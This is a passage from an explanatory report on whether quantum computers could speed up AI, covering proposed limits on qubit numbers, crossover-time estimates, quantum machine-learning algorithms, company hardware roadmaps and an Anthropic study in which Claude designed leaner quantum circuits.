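*Rational Quantum Mechanics* (2025), by the Oxford physicist Tim Palmer, puts the limit much lower. Palmer proposes that the squared size and the phase of an amplitude can only be fractions with a large fixed denominator, L. In his theory N qubits hold N × L bits, while an ordinary quantum state of N qubits has 2ᴺ⁺¹ − 2 independent quantities. The limit is the largest number of qubits that has at least one bit per quantity. If L were 16, the limit would be five, because five qubits would have 80 bits for 62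 quantities but six would have only 96 bits for 126. For large L the limit is about log₂ L.

Palmer thinks gravity sets L. He divides the Planck energy, about a billion joules, by the gravitational energy needed to separate the two versions of a qubit in superposition. Gravity is so weak that L is enormous:

| Qubit | L | Limit on qubits |
|---|---|---|
| Electron in a quantum dot | 10⁶⁴ to 10⁷⁰ | About 200 |
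| Infrared photon | 10⁹¹ | About 300 |
| Trapped ion | 10¹⁰⁹ | About 400 |
| Any possible technology | 10²⁹⁸ | About 1,000 |

The figure for ions should be about 360, since 10¹⁰⁹ is 2³⁶². Palmer gives no figure for superconducting circuits or neutral atoms. The limit is on perfect qubits and applies only to states spread across all the amplitudes, as in Shor's algorithm. A superconductor contains far more than 1,000 electrons, but they move together and use very few of the states available to them.

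He notes that a separate argument by another physicist, Paul Davies, gives a similar number. Davies started from an estimate that the universe can hold about 10¹²² bits and pointed out that a state of more than about 400 entangled qubits has more amplitudes than that. The number of amplitudes doesn't by itself imply a limit, because 405 coins have just as many probabilities, and those don't have to be stored anywhere. Whether amplitudes have to be stored is part of an old dispute about what quantum states are, and the argument limits the number of qubits only if they do.

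Palmer's theory depends on a chain of assumptions. *the 1000 qubit ceiling*, a blog post for security professionals, points out that no experiment has ever detected discrete amplitudes. According to quantum.security, experiments have also ruled out the simplest version of the model of gravitational collapse that Palmer takes his energy formula from. He replies that his theory does not change the Schrödinger equation and predicts none of the energy loss those experiments looked for. His reply answers the conflict with experiment but gives no positive reason to trust the formula.

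### What a hundred qubits can rule out

Physicists mostly reject these proposals because they would overturn theories that have passed every test. In *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”*, Aaronson told a commenter that a deviation from quantum mechanics in circuits of several thousand operations "would've been the biggest news in science". He added that, by existing estimates, gravity would noticeably disturb a quantum computer only if it were astronomical in size.

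This reply works best against 't Hooft and Palmer. It is weaker against Kalai, who keeps quantum mechanics and changes only the assumptions about noise. He agrees, though, that the consequences for physics would be large if he is right. For instance, exotic states of matter such as the Majorana modes Microsoft wants would be unattainable, and many complicated quantum states would be impossible to reproduce, even from an exact description.

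Craig Gidney, whose factoring estimates assume that error correction works, warned in a reply to Aaronson that existing experiments probably would not have caught an unexpected source of errors. Bursts of radiation once kept the error rate of Google's repetition codes from falling below about one in a million. A surface code that fails once in a thousand cycles would not have revealed that limit. The repetition codes now reach one in ten billion, but they barely entangle their data qubits, so they are a weak test of Kalai's conjecture. Experiments on strongly entangled codes of up to about a hundred qubits rule out unknown errors more frequent than roughly one in 100,000 cycles on Helios and one in 1,000 on Willow. Rarer errors are still possible, and so are errors that appear only in larger codes.

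| Claim | Result that would refute it | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Entangled qubits always fail together | A distance-15 surface code (449 qubits) that works as the standard theory predicts | Indirect gates that scramble both qubits at a rate near t on several platforms |
| Noisy machines have no advantage | Independently checked samples that classical computers still cannot imitate | Gate errors that stop falling on every platform |
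| Palmer's cap on qubits | Factoring a 2,048-bit number, which takes about 1,400 logical qubits | Answers that turn to noise beyond a few hundred logical qubits while physical errors stay the same |

Kalai himself uses the distance-15 code as an example. If his conjecture forces absurd noise on such a state, he concludes that nobody can make it. Palmer chose factoring because Shor's algorithm uses the widely spread states his limit applies to. Breaking a 256-bit elliptic-curve key takes about 1,200 logical qubits and far fewer gates than factoring, so it would probably provide evidence against his limit sooner.

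Gidney wants a result so clear that nobody needs statistics to interpret it. He will declare victory over the sceptics once a group achieves an error rate of about one in a trillion logical operations, and he puts the chance of that happening before 2030 above 90%.

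## Would a large quantum computer speed up AI training or inference?

Even if engineers build a quantum computer with thousands of reliable logical qubits, speeding up AI would require a quantum algorithm that does the main work of AI chips, multiplying matrices, in few enough steps to make up for how slow each step is. Quadratic speedups exist for a wide range of tasks. Exponential speedups exist for some problems in linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, but only under strict conditions.

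### The crossover time

Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2021), in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, calculated how long a computation has to run before a quantum computer overtakes classical ones. Suppose a quantum program takes M steps of t_q seconds each, while a classical program takes Mᵏ steps of t_c seconds. The exponent k is the degree of the speedup, so a quadratic speedup has k = 2. If S processors share the classical work equally, they finish in Mᵏ × t_c/S seconds. This equals the quantum time, M × t_q, when M^(k−1) = t_q × S/t_c. Multiplying that M by t_q gives the crossover time:

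T* = t_q (t_q S/t_c)^(1/(k−1))

A step takes much longer on a quantum computer than on an ordinary processor. Babbush and colleagues estimate that one Toffoli gate takes about 170 microseconds on a superconducting machine with a distance-30 surface code. They doubt that any useful step needs fewer than 100 of these gates, which would take 17 milliseconds. They assume that an ordinary processor does the work of one Toffoli gate per clock cycle, so it finishes the same step in 33 nanoseconds. This assumption favours the quantum computer, because many operations that take a classical chip one cycle would take thousands of Toffoli gates.

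With rounder values of 10 milliseconds for t_q and 10 nanoseconds for t_c, the crossover times are:

| Speedup | Against one processor | Against a million processors |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic (k = 2) | 2.8 hours | About 300 years |
| Cubic (k = 3) | 10 seconds | 2.8 hours |
| Quartic (k = 4) | 1 second | 100 seconds |

A million processors is a fair comparison, because most tasks with a quadratic speedup are easy to split among processors and a single GPU already has thousands of arithmetic units. In a more detailed example, Babbush and colleagues analyzed simulated annealing, a method for finding good settings of many linked switches. With 512 switches, the quantum computer would need 320 days to catch up with one processor core and 880,000 years to catch up with a million cores.

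Faster gates help a lot because the crossover time for a quadratic speedup is proportional to the square of t_q. Gidney's factoring machine supplies a Toffoli gate every 25 microseconds, about seven times as fast as Babbush and colleagues assumed, which would cut the 300 years to about seven. If a machine with millisecond cycles had gates a thousand times slower, its crossover would come a million times later.

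Adding quantum computers speeds up a search less than adding classical ones does. A hundred classical machines can search a list a hundred times as fast as one. If a hundred quantum computers each use Grover's algorithm on a hundredth of the list, each one needs a tenth of the steps, so they finish only ten times as fast.

Bitcoin mining shows how much this matters. Miners try inputs to a scrambling function until an output falls below a target, which took about 2⁷⁹ attempts in January 2025. Grover's algorithm would need about 600 billion steps. Dallaire-Demers (2026), in *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining*, puts each step at about 300,000 T gates. At one T gate per microsecond, a machine would take nearly 6,000 years. Miners find a valid input about every ten minutes, and matching that pace would take about 10¹⁷ such machines. Dallaire-Demers, in work funded by the company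 BTQ Technologies, estimates that the full system would need 10²³ physical qubits and draw 10²⁵ watts, a few percent of the Sun's output.

### Search and matrix multiplication

AI developers face a search problem when they choose a network's hyperparameters before training. These are settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* (Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues, 2025) examines whether Grover's algorithm could speed up that search. They estimate that a quantum computer works about 10¹³ times more slowly than GPUs that cost the same. Slower gates account for a factor of a thousand, error correction for a hundred, and the GPUs' parallel units for a hundred million. Grover's quadratic speedup makes up for that only on lists longer than 10²⁶ items, because the square root of 10²⁶ is 10¹³. For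 hyperparameters, their forecasting model gives 10²⁴ candidates, while the largest search they know of ran several hundred experiments.

Even one lookup would be impractical, because the quantum computer would have to train a network inside the quantum program to check a candidate. Suppose the training run takes only 10¹⁵ FLOPs, which is one second of work for a modern AI chip. At a thousand Toffoli gates per FLOP and 25 microseconds per gate, the lookup would take about 800,000 years. Grover's algorithm also fails if the same candidate scores differently each time, which happens when training involves random choices.

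Matrix multiplication is more directly relevant to AI. The ordinary method takes about n³ steps to multiply two n-by-n matrices, and a quantum method takes about n²/ε, where ε is the error it allows in the result. Ignoring ε, the quantum method saves a factor of n. Meta's largest Llama 3 model uses matrices with about 16,000 rows, so the saving would be at most about 16,000-fold, compared with a slowdown of 10¹³. The saving would match the slowdown only for matrices with about 10¹³ rows.

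Quantum algorithms offer a similarly small gain for attention, the part of a language model that compares every token in a text with every other. If each token matters to at most 100 others, the best quantum method that Gundlach and colleagues found reduces the computation by a factor of about 100 for a text of a million tokens.

### What a quantum linear solver returns

Exponential speedups could overcome a slowdown of 10¹³. In 2009 Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published an algorithm for systems of linear equations, now known as HHL. Most proposals for exponential speedups in machine learning build on it or its successors.

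The equations 1.5x + 0.5y = 1 and 0.5x + 1.5y = 0 have the solution x = 0.75 and y = −0.25. HHL stores the right-hand side, (1, 0), as the amplitudes of a qubit. The matrix of coefficients doubles any vector along (1, 1) and leaves any vector along (1, −1) unchanged. The algorithm splits the right-hand side into parts along these two directions, estimates the matrix's multiplier for each part through interference, and divides each part by its multiplier using an extra qubit. The result is a qubit with amplitudes 0.95 and −0.32, which have the same ratio as x and y.

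Measuring this qubit gives 0 about 90% of the time and 1 about 10% of the time. Each run returns one random position, and even many runs of this measurement would not reveal the minus sign. HHL's output is useful for computing a summary of the solution, such as its overlap with another vector.

HHL's advantage comes from the size of the problems it can handle, since the solution to a system with a trillion unknowns fits into 40 qubits. *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training* (Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues, 2026) gives HHL's running time as proportional to log(N) × s²κ²/ε. Here N is the number of unknowns, s is the largest number of nonzero coefficients in any equation, and ε is the error. The condition number, κ, is the ratio of the matrix's largest multiplier to its smallest, which is 2 in the example. If s or κ grows in proportion to N, the exponential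 speedup disappears.

### Getting data in and answers out

HHL, a quantum algorithm for solving linear systems, requires the right-hand side to be loaded into the amplitudes of a quantum state first. A quantum gate has only a few adjustable settings, so loading N arbitrary numbers takes about N gates. An ordinary computer can often solve a sparse, well-conditioned system in a modest multiple of N steps, so loading alone can take about as long as solving the problem classically.

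Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023) argue in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality* that a useful quantum application must need little data and offer a speedup greater than quadratic. All three worked at Microsoft, which made the Majorana 1 quantum chip. Their estimate of input speed assumes 10,000 qubits, 10 microseconds per gate and one gate for each bit, which gives a billion bits a second. Nvidia's Rubin chip reads its memory about 128,000 times as fast. At a billion bits a second, reading 70 billion one-byte weights takes more than nine minutes, and the quantum computer would have to read them again after each measurement.

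Many quantum machine-learning algorithms avoid this limit by assuming quantum random access memory (QRAM), which takes a superposition of addresses and returns a superposition of the data stored there. One design is a tree of quantum switches in which each address qubit sets the switches at one level. To reach eight entries, it needs three address qubits and seven switches. A lookup passes through only three levels, so it is fast, but the hardware still needs about one switch per entry.

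A QRAM for 70 billion weights would need about 70 billion switches. If each switch needed the 1,352 physical qubits that Gidney allots to a logical qubit in use, the QRAM would need about 10¹⁴ physical qubits, a hundred million times as many as his whole factoring machine. Designs that tolerate some noise in the switches would need fewer. Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026) write in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* that the classical processors needed to run a QRAM could often solve the original problem themselves.

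Reading out a full solution is just as slow, because recovering all N amplitudes with total error ε takes at least about N/ε² copies of the state, and each copy requires a new run of the algorithm. For a billion weights and a total error of 1%, that is about 10 trillion runs.

### Classical algorithms that caught up

In 2018, Ewin Tang eliminated a quantum speedup with a classical recommendation algorithm, which predicts what a customer will like from other customers' choices. It relies on the idea that if a quantum algorithm can assume its data sits in a convenient memory, a fair comparison should give the classical algorithm a convenient memory too.

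A quantum computer that holds the list (3, 4) as amplitudes returns the first position 36% of the time and the second 64% when measured, in proportion to the squares of the numbers. Tang pointed out that a classical computer can make the same random choices if it stores running totals of the squares. In a recommendation problem, a few patterns of taste account for most of the table of users' preferences, so a modest sample of rows and columns is enough to approximate it. The classical running time then grows with the logarithm of the table's size, as the quantum running time does. Tang later gave similar algorithms for principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation in a data set, and for a simple kind of clustering. Researchers call finding such classical counterparts to quantum algorithms dequantization.

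Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Quantum Deep Learning* that apparent quantum advantages can disappear when the classical algorithm gets comparable access to the data. But these dequantized algorithms are still polynomially slower than the quantum ones, and they need data that a few patterns can summarise. They do not work for the sparse systems of linear equations that HHL was designed to solve. A fast classical method for all of those systems would let an ordinary computer efficiently simulate any quantum computer, which few experts think possible.

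### Training as one huge system of equations

In 2024 Junyu Liu's team proposed using a quantum linear solver to train a neural network, with a running time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of weights. Ordinary training repeatedly calculates the gradient, which measures how the network's error would change with each weight, and then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The equations for these steps usually involve products of weights, so they are not linear.

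Liu's team makes the training equations linear by treating each product of weights as a separate unknown. If a training step changes a weight w to 0.9w + 0.1w², for example, they call w² a new unknown, v, and the rule becomes 0.9w + 0.1v. The rule for v then involves w³ and w⁴, so the list of unknowns never ends, and the method has to cut it off at some power. With products of up to three weights, a network with a million weights has about 10¹⁸ unknowns for each training step. No classical computer could store them, but 67 qubits have enough amplitudes to assign one to every unknown across 100 steps.

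Wolf and colleagues at Germany's Fraunhofer institute for cognitive systems estimated when this method would overtake a classical computer. They made three comparisons, each more realistic than the one before. These are the results if the trained network keeps only 100 nonzero weights:

| Quantum work included | Classical rival | Crossover size | Crossover time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving the equations | A classical solver for the same equations | 1,000 weights | 10⁹ seconds (about 30 years) |
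| Also loading data and reading the answer | The same solver | 1 million weights | 10¹⁹ seconds |
| Also calculating the gradient | Ordinary training | 10²¹ weights | Over 10²⁰ seconds |

The crossover time is ten billion times longer in the second row than in the first because readout, which recovers 100 weights to the required precision, takes about 100³/0.01², or ten billion, runs of the solver. The last row uses a much better classical method for comparison, ordinary training, which never creates the 10¹⁸ extra unknowns. If the number of nonzero weights instead grows slowly with the size of the network, the crossover comes somewhat sooner, but still beyond 10²⁰ weights and 10¹⁹ seconds. DeepSeek-V3 has about 150 million times fewer weights than that, and 10¹⁹ seconds is more than 20 times the age of the universe. If a tenth of the weights are nonzero, there is no crossover once the estimate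 includes readout.

Even beyond the crossover, the quantum method can be at most about 100 times as fast, because an ordinary computer still has to calculate one full gradient for every 100 training steps.

Some of the study's assumptions favour the quantum computer. The classical computer runs at only a billion FLOPs a second, a millionth of a modern AI chip's speed, and a T gate takes just 10 nanoseconds, which is 2,500 times as fast as Gidney's machine produces Toffoli gates. The choice of solver favours the classical computer. Wolf and colleagues used an older type because nobody has published a full error-corrected estimate for the newer one that Liu's team had in mind. If the two solvers had similar constant factors, the newer one could be a few hundred thousand times as fast, but using one modern AI chip would make the classical side about a million times as fast.

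The method also works reliably only if the network's error curves upwards in every direction around the solution, which is rarely true of real networks. Wolf and colleagues did not check whether the resulting models would be accurate.

Gundlach and colleagues found other proposals for training that have similar conditions. One uses HHL to imitate a very wide neural network and could reach an answer in time that grows with the logarithm of the number of training examples. Its inventors checked that a standard set of handwritten digits meets the conditions. But the method needs QRAM and doesn't produce weights that an ordinary computer could use.

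Some researchers consider grouping training data a more promising use of quantum computers. AI companies group similar documents to remove duplicates and pick useful examples, and the output is small, just a few group centres. The running time of a quantum clustering method depends only weakly on the number of documents, provided that they form clear groups and are stored in quantum random-access memory (QRAM). That could matter for collections of 10¹³ tokens, if anyone can build a QRAM that large.

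### Running a trained network

Inference seems to suit a quantum computer better than training, because the output can be tiny. A language model picks its next token at random from a set of probabilities, and measuring a quantum state also gives a random result with set probabilities. *Accelerating Inference for Multilayer Neural Networks with Quantum Computers* (Rattew, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents quantum circuits for image-recognition networks that resemble ResNet. These circuits keep the calculation in quantum form from input to output, whereas earlier designs had to measure the state after every layer and load it again.

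The speedup depends on what a QRAM holds:

- With no QRAM, the speedup over an exact classical calculation is quadratic, for shallow networks of a simplified type.
- With the weights in QRAM, the speedup for such networks is quartic.
- With the weights and the input both in QRAM, the cost grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input size.

In the last of these cases, the number of steps also grows exponentially with the number of layers. If each layer multiplied the steps by 20, about the base-2 logarithm of the size of a million-number input, three layers would take 8,000 steps but ten would take 10 trillion. Modern networks often have dozens of layers. The quadratic and quartic speedups are also relative to exact classical calculation, while the quantum method is allowed a small error, so a good approximate classical method could reduce the quantum advantage.

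A more general problem with inference is that each calculation is small. One pass through a model with 70 billion weights takes about 140 billion FLOPs. With a quartic speedup, which nobody has found, a quantum computer would need about 600 steps, or 6 seconds at 10 milliseconds a step. With a quadratic speedup, it would need about an hour. A Rubin chip takes about 4 milliseconds. Serving a billion users requires many more passes but doesn't make any of them larger, and a quantum speedup grows only with the size of a single problem.

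### Saving memory instead of time

The strongest theoretical result in favour of quantum machine learning is about memory, and it does not require QRAM. Zhao and colleagues, including researchers at Google and Oratomic, found a way to use each piece of data once and then discard it.

In their simplest example, a function assigns 0 or 1 to each of N inputs, and a quantum algorithm needs to reverse the sign of the amplitude of every input whose value is 1. For each random example with the value 1, the machine slightly rotates the phase of that input's amplitude. With four inputs and 400 examples, each rotation is 1.8 degrees. Each input comes up about 100 times, so the rotations for an input with the value 1 add up to about 180 degrees, which reverses the sign. The randomness of the examples leaves an error of about N/M, where M is the number of examples. An algorithm that needs this operation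 Q times, with a total error of ε, therefore uses about NQ²/ε examples.

Zhao and colleagues prove that a quantum computer can use this method to classify data, find its main directions of variation and solve linear systems with a number of qubits that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. A classical computer that sees the same number of examples needs memory nearly proportional to that size. The proof doesn't rely on any conjecture about computation, which is rare in this field. The team also estimated that fewer than 60 logical qubits could replace 10,000 to a million times as many stored numbers when judging whether film reviews are positive and analysing which genes are active in blood cells.

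The practical saving is less impressive. A million times 60 is 60 million numbers, or about 240 megabytes, which any phone can hold. Sixty logical qubits of the size Gidney assumes would need about 80,000 physical ones. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a classical computer with enough memory needs about as many steps as the quantum computer and may be faster in practice. They also predicted the quantum computer's accuracy from their theorems and did not simulate the full circuits.

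The advantage would matter for data too large to store, such as the output of a particle collider, but processing that much data would be slow. If each example took 100 Toffoli gates, run one after another at Gidney's speed, a quantum computer could process about 13 billion examples a year, few enough to fit on a few ordinary hard drives. Many of the rotations can happen in any order, so a larger machine might run them in parallel. Zhao and colleagues leave that design to future work.

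### Quantum neural networks

Another approach replaces part of the neural network with a quantum circuit. The input sets the angles of some of the circuit's gates. The circuit runs many times, and its output is the average of the measurements. During training, an ordinary computer uses that average to adjust the angles of the other gates.

Training a quantum circuit requires the slope of the error with respect to each of the circuit's angles. An ordinary neural network gets all its slopes at once by working backwards through stored intermediate results, which takes about twice as long as running the network forwards. A quantum circuit can't store copies of its intermediate states, so the usual method runs the circuit at two settings of each angle. A circuit with a million angles therefore needs two million separate averages for every training step.

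The slopes can also become too small to measure. In 2018 Jarrod McClean and colleagues showed that in large, randomly chosen circuits, nearly every slope shrinks exponentially toward zero as qubits are added, a problem known as a barren plateau. A random circuit spreads the state so evenly over its amplitudes that changing one angle barely affects the average. If the typical slope for n qubits is 2^(−n/2), it is about 3 × 10⁻⁸ for 50 qubits. The random error in an average of R runs is about 1/√R, so reducing the error to the size of that slope takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ runs, or 36 years at a million runs a second.

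Researchers can avoid the plateau by using shallow circuits or ones with a special structure. But Ji and colleagues point out that circuits that can represent many functions are often hard to train, and circuits that are easy to train are often simple enough for a classical computer to simulate. Nobody has proved that this conflict is unavoidable, and finding circuits that can represent many functions, are easy to train and are hard to simulate classically is a central open problem in the field.

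Experiments so far are not very encouraging. *Hybrid Quantum Neural Networks* (Monbroussou, Periyasamy and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard classical methods often match or beat quantum classifiers in large benchmark studies. Entanglement often made no difference to the results and sometimes made them worse. The review comes from Terra Quantum, a company that sells quantum technology and so has no reason to understate the technology's results. It also cites a classification task with a proven exponential quantum advantage, assuming that a standard code-breaking problem is hard for classical computers. But the labels in that task come from the code-breaking problem, and photographs and text do not resemble that problem.

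### Learning from quantum data

The case for quantum machine learning is much stronger when the data are quantum states, such as those of a material or a molecule. Measuring a qubit's value destroys information about its phase, so an experimenter with one copy of a state has to choose which to measure. With two copies, the experimenter can measure both whether their values agree and whether their phases agree, because these two joint measurements don't disturb each other.

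A system of 20 qubits has about a trillion such properties. Monbroussou and colleagues describe a proof that, for some tasks, a learner needs exponentially fewer experiments if it can store copies of a quantum state in a quantum memory and measure them together rather than separately. Google confirmed the effect on its Sycamore chip, but the chip prepared the states itself. Moving a quantum state from a real material into a quantum computer without spoiling it is much harder.

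Much of the learning can still happen on ordinary chips. Researchers designed quantum convolutional networks to recognise phases of matter, such as different kinds of magnetism, directly from quantum states. Later work found that a classical program does as well on the usual test problems when given simple measurements of the same states.

### Making training data for AI

A quantum computer could also produce training data for AI. Simulating a molecule meets both of Hoefler and colleagues' conditions, since the input is a short list of atoms, the output can be a single energy, and the speedup may be exponential. AI models that predict the behaviour of molecules and materials learn mostly from approximate classical calculations, so they inherit the errors in those calculations. The errors are worst where electrons interact strongly, as in FeMoco, and quantum computers should handle those cases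 best.

A quantum computer would produce training data slowly. If calculating one energy takes 17 hours, as it would for FeMoco on Gidney's machine, the computer could produce about 500 a year. That is far too few to train a large model from scratch, but it might be enough to correct a model already trained on millions of faster, approximate calculations, as long as the approximations have similar errors across related molecules. Smaller molecules would be faster to simulate, but classical methods already handle many of them well.

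There is some theoretical support for using a quantum computer only to build the data set, then training and running the AI model on ordinary chips. Monbroussou and colleagues cite a result that a classical model with enough data can sometimes predict as well as a quantum one, even where each example would be hard to calculate from scratch on a classical computer.

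## When could any of this hardware matter for AI?

Simulating molecules to produce training data for AI would take a quantum computer with more than a thousand reliable logical qubits. Several companies have published target dates for machines approaching that size. Makers of optical, analog and superconducting chips have published fewer targets, so the best guide to their timing is how long earlier chip technologies took to reach mass production.

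### The quantum companies' plans

IBM expects to deliver Starling, its first fault-tolerant computer, in 2029, and its 2025 roadmap includes a larger successor, Blue Jay. Quantinuum plans a fault-tolerant machine called Apollo, also for 2029. In October, Quantinuum (2026) announced that Helios's error rate of five in a million (5 × 10⁻⁶) was already within Apollo's target range. The company's 2024 roadmap gives that range as 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰, so Helios has reached only the least demanding end.

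QuEra, which builds neutral-atom computers, plans to offer a machine called Libra through Amazon's cloud service in 2028 (QuEra, 2026). Ten days after announcing Libra, it described a larger system with more than 20,000 atoms (QuEra, 2026). Google said in 2021 that it aimed to build a useful error-corrected computer by 2029. PsiQuantum, which uses photons, announced in 2024 that it would have a machine running in Brisbane by the end of 2027.

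| Machine | Planned date | Logical qubits | Reliable operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsiQuantum, Brisbane | End of 2027 | Not stated (about a million physical qubits) | Not stated |
| QuEra's Libra | 2028 | Over 256 | About 1 million |
| QuEra's larger system | 2028–2029 | Over 1,000 | About 1 billion |
| Quantinuum's Apollo | 2029 | Hundreds | Not stated |
| IBM's Starling | 2029 | 200 | 100 million |
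| Google | 2029 | Not stated (about a million physical qubits) | Not stated |
| IBM's Blue Jay | 2033 | 2,000 | 1 billion |

Counting only operations can understate errors, because a logical qubit can also fail while it waits. Libra's projected error rate is one in a million. If that rate applies to each of 256 logical qubits at every step, the machine would average one error about every 3,900 steps.

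The FeMoco calculation now takes about 340 million Toffoli gates, according to The Vanguard USA's *Claude designs leaner quantum circuits in Anthropic study*. QuEra's larger system, with 1,000 logical qubits and an error rate of one in a billion, would have about 340 errors in that many steps. QuEra hopes to keep waiting qubits in denser codes, with a projected error rate of around 10⁻¹³. Waiting qubits would then cause about 0.03 errors per run and the gates about 0.3, so roughly seven runs in ten would succeed. The machine would probably also need several hundred more logical qubits, since the earlier estimate for FeMoco was 1,459.

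IBM is further from its Starling targets in operations than in qubits. Its July 2026 sampling experiment used 70 logical qubits, about a third of Starling's target. IT-Online's *Researchers achieve quantum advantage* (2026) reports that the encoded operations failed about a tenth as often as unprotected ones. But the circuit had only about 2,900 two-qubit and T gates, and Starling's target is roughly 35,000 times that number. The machine also discarded faulty runs instead of correcting them.

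### Past promises

QuEra has already missed a similar schedule. Live Science's *World's 1st fault-tolerant quantum computer launching this year* (2024) reported that the company planned a machine with 10 logical qubits for late 2024, one with 30 for 2025, and one with 100 logical qubits and more than 10,000 atoms for 2026. The largest published computations with atoms still use fewer than 500 atoms. QuEra has installed a machine with some logical-qubit abilities in Japan, and it says it runs fault-tolerant systems in-house, but it now calls Libra its first fault-tolerant computer. Its date for 100 logical qubits has therefore moved from 2026 to 2028.

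IBM met its early targets for physical qubits, including a chip with 1,121 of them in 2023. It then dropped a planned 2025 machine with more than 4,000 qubits and turned to smaller, more accurate chips. Quantinuum promised in its 2024 roadmap to release a 96-ion Helios in 2025, and launched it that November with 98 ions.

Live Science's 2024 article gave 2029 as the date for IBM's first commercial fault-tolerant machine, so that date has held for nearly three years. This is only weak evidence that IBM will meet it, because companies rarely have to move a date until it is close. Quantinuum warns investors that its error-correction results may not carry over to larger machines or to logical computation. Companies routinely publish such warnings, but these concerns are justified because no one has yet run a long program on many logical qubits.

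### Outside judgements

DARPA's benchmarking programme is the most thorough outside check, because its evaluators see companies' confidential plans. In its last phase, Stage C, government teams test the hardware itself. The Vanguard USA's *DARPA adds four teams to final stage of quantum benchmarking* reports that Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ joined Microsoft and PsiQuantum in Stage C in October 2026. IonQ's agreement runs through 2029 and could be worth up to $300 million.

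The programme's managing director, Micah Stoutimore, has become more confident that someone will build a machine by 2033 whose results are worth more than they cost. In March 2026 he called it likely but said it was unclear which team would succeed (Collins, 2026, *DARPA Launches New QBI Solicitation to Evaluate Utility-Scale Quantum Computing Concepts*). In October he said DARPA increasingly expected it.

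Companies can reach Stage C without showing that their qubits work. Microsoft is there although nobody has confirmed that it has made a topological qubit. *DARPA Advances 11 Companies to Next Quantum Benchmarking Initiative Phase* (Smith, 2025) lists Quantinuum and QuEra among the companies that entered the previous stage. Neither had reached Stage C by October 2026, even though both have published stronger error-correction results than Microsoft or PsiQuantum. DARPA expects more companies to advance.

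Surveyed experts have been more cautious. For the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report*, Michele Mosca and Marco Piani asked 32 experts in 2024 when a quantum computer might break a 2,048-bit RSA key within a day. The average probability for the next ten years was between 19% and 34%, depending on how one interprets the ranges the experts chose. Breaking RSA and the FeMoco calculation need machines of about the same size, so these experts do disagree with DARPA. Much has changed since the survey, though, including Gidney's estimate that fewer than a million physical qubits would be enough. The US Government Accountability Office reported in October 2026 that most industry experts expect a code-breaking machine, possibly as soon as the 2030s.

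Aaronson also became more optimistic after 2025, when several kinds of hardware reached two-qubit error rates below 0.1%. At the end of that year he wrote that he took the companies' plans for 2028 and 2029 more seriously, though he still didn't know how many years it would take or which hardware would succeed first. For machine learning he expects only modest benefits, and probably not for a while. He separates companies that are solving technical problems from those that sell investors a story about quantum computers transforming machine learning and finance. He criticised IonQ in particular for claiming that quantum computers, unlike AI, won't hallucinate because they are deterministic. The claim is wrong because measurement results are random.

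If DARPA is right, AI companies might be able to buy accurate energy calculations for difficult-to-simulate molecules in the early 2030s. None of these judgements suggests that quantum computers will train or run AI models by then.

### From laboratory to factory

Other kinds of new hardware have to go through the chip industry, which adopts new technology slowly. For example, chipmakers use light to print circuit patterns onto wafers, and shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, but air and glass absorb it, so the machines have to work in a vacuum with mirrors instead of lenses. Researchers in Japan projected the first EUV images in the mid-1980s, but for many years the light sources were too dim to print enough wafers an hour, and volume production began only around 2019.

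| Technology | Early demonstration | Volume production | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | 1986 | 2019 | 33 |
| Transistors with the gate wrapped all the way round the channel | 1988 | 2022 | 34 |
| Transistors with a raised, fin-shaped channel | 1989 | 2012 | 23 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 2008, when development began | 2015 | 7 |

High-bandwidth memory took less time because it stacks ordinary DRAM, which factories already knew how to make. Photonic chips and Extropic's p-bits could also take less time because they use existing factory processes. Transistors made from MoS₂ need new materials and production steps. Researchers made the first good single-layer ones in 2011, and adding 23 to 34 years gives 2034 to 2045. Nanotube transistors date from 1998 and today's pulse-based superconducting logic from 1985, so both are already slow by this standard.

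These comparisons make new technologies look better than they should, because the table leaves out the ones that failed, including some that reached the market. In 2015, Intel and Micron announced 3D XPoint, a memory denser than DRAM and faster than flash storage. It went on sale but never became cheap enough to win many customers from either. Micron gave up on it in 2021 and Intel in 2022.

A new AI chip has to compete with a whole industry. A leading-edge factory costs more than $20 billion, and ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, and a start-up with small orders has little influence over them. Programmers have been writing for Nvidia's CUDA software system since 2007, so a newcomer has to supply fast versions of the same operations or persuade AI companies to rewrite their code. The chip also has to be good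 enough at running existing models, because few companies would retrain a successful model just to suit a chip.

Meanwhile, silicon's energy efficiency keeps improving. At 40% a year, a new technology's tenfold advantage in energy disappears in about seven years. High-bandwidth memory, the fastest case in the table, took that long.

### Designing quantum circuits with AI

AI might shorten some of these waits. The clearest evidence so far comes from quantum programs. In October 2026, Andi Gu and colleagues at Anthropic, Harvard and QuEra posted a preprint in which Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos 5 designed circuits for eight common building blocks of these programs. Claude wrote each design as a Python program. A separate program on an ordinary computer checked whether the design was correct and scored it by multiplying the number of logical qubits by the number of gates. Claude used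 the score to plan its next attempt.

The product of qubits and gates fell 4.1-fold for a chemistry routine and more than 9,100-fold for a decoder used in a quantum optimisation algorithm. According to Lupa.cz's *Kvantové počítače*, the decoder is for Hermitian codes, a family of error-correcting codes, and its qubit count fell from about 190,000 to under 2,400. That is a factor of about 80, so its gate count must have fallen by a factor of more than 110. The gain was probably so large because earlier designers had put little effort into the reference circuit. Many groups have spent years improving chemistry circuits, which gained much less.

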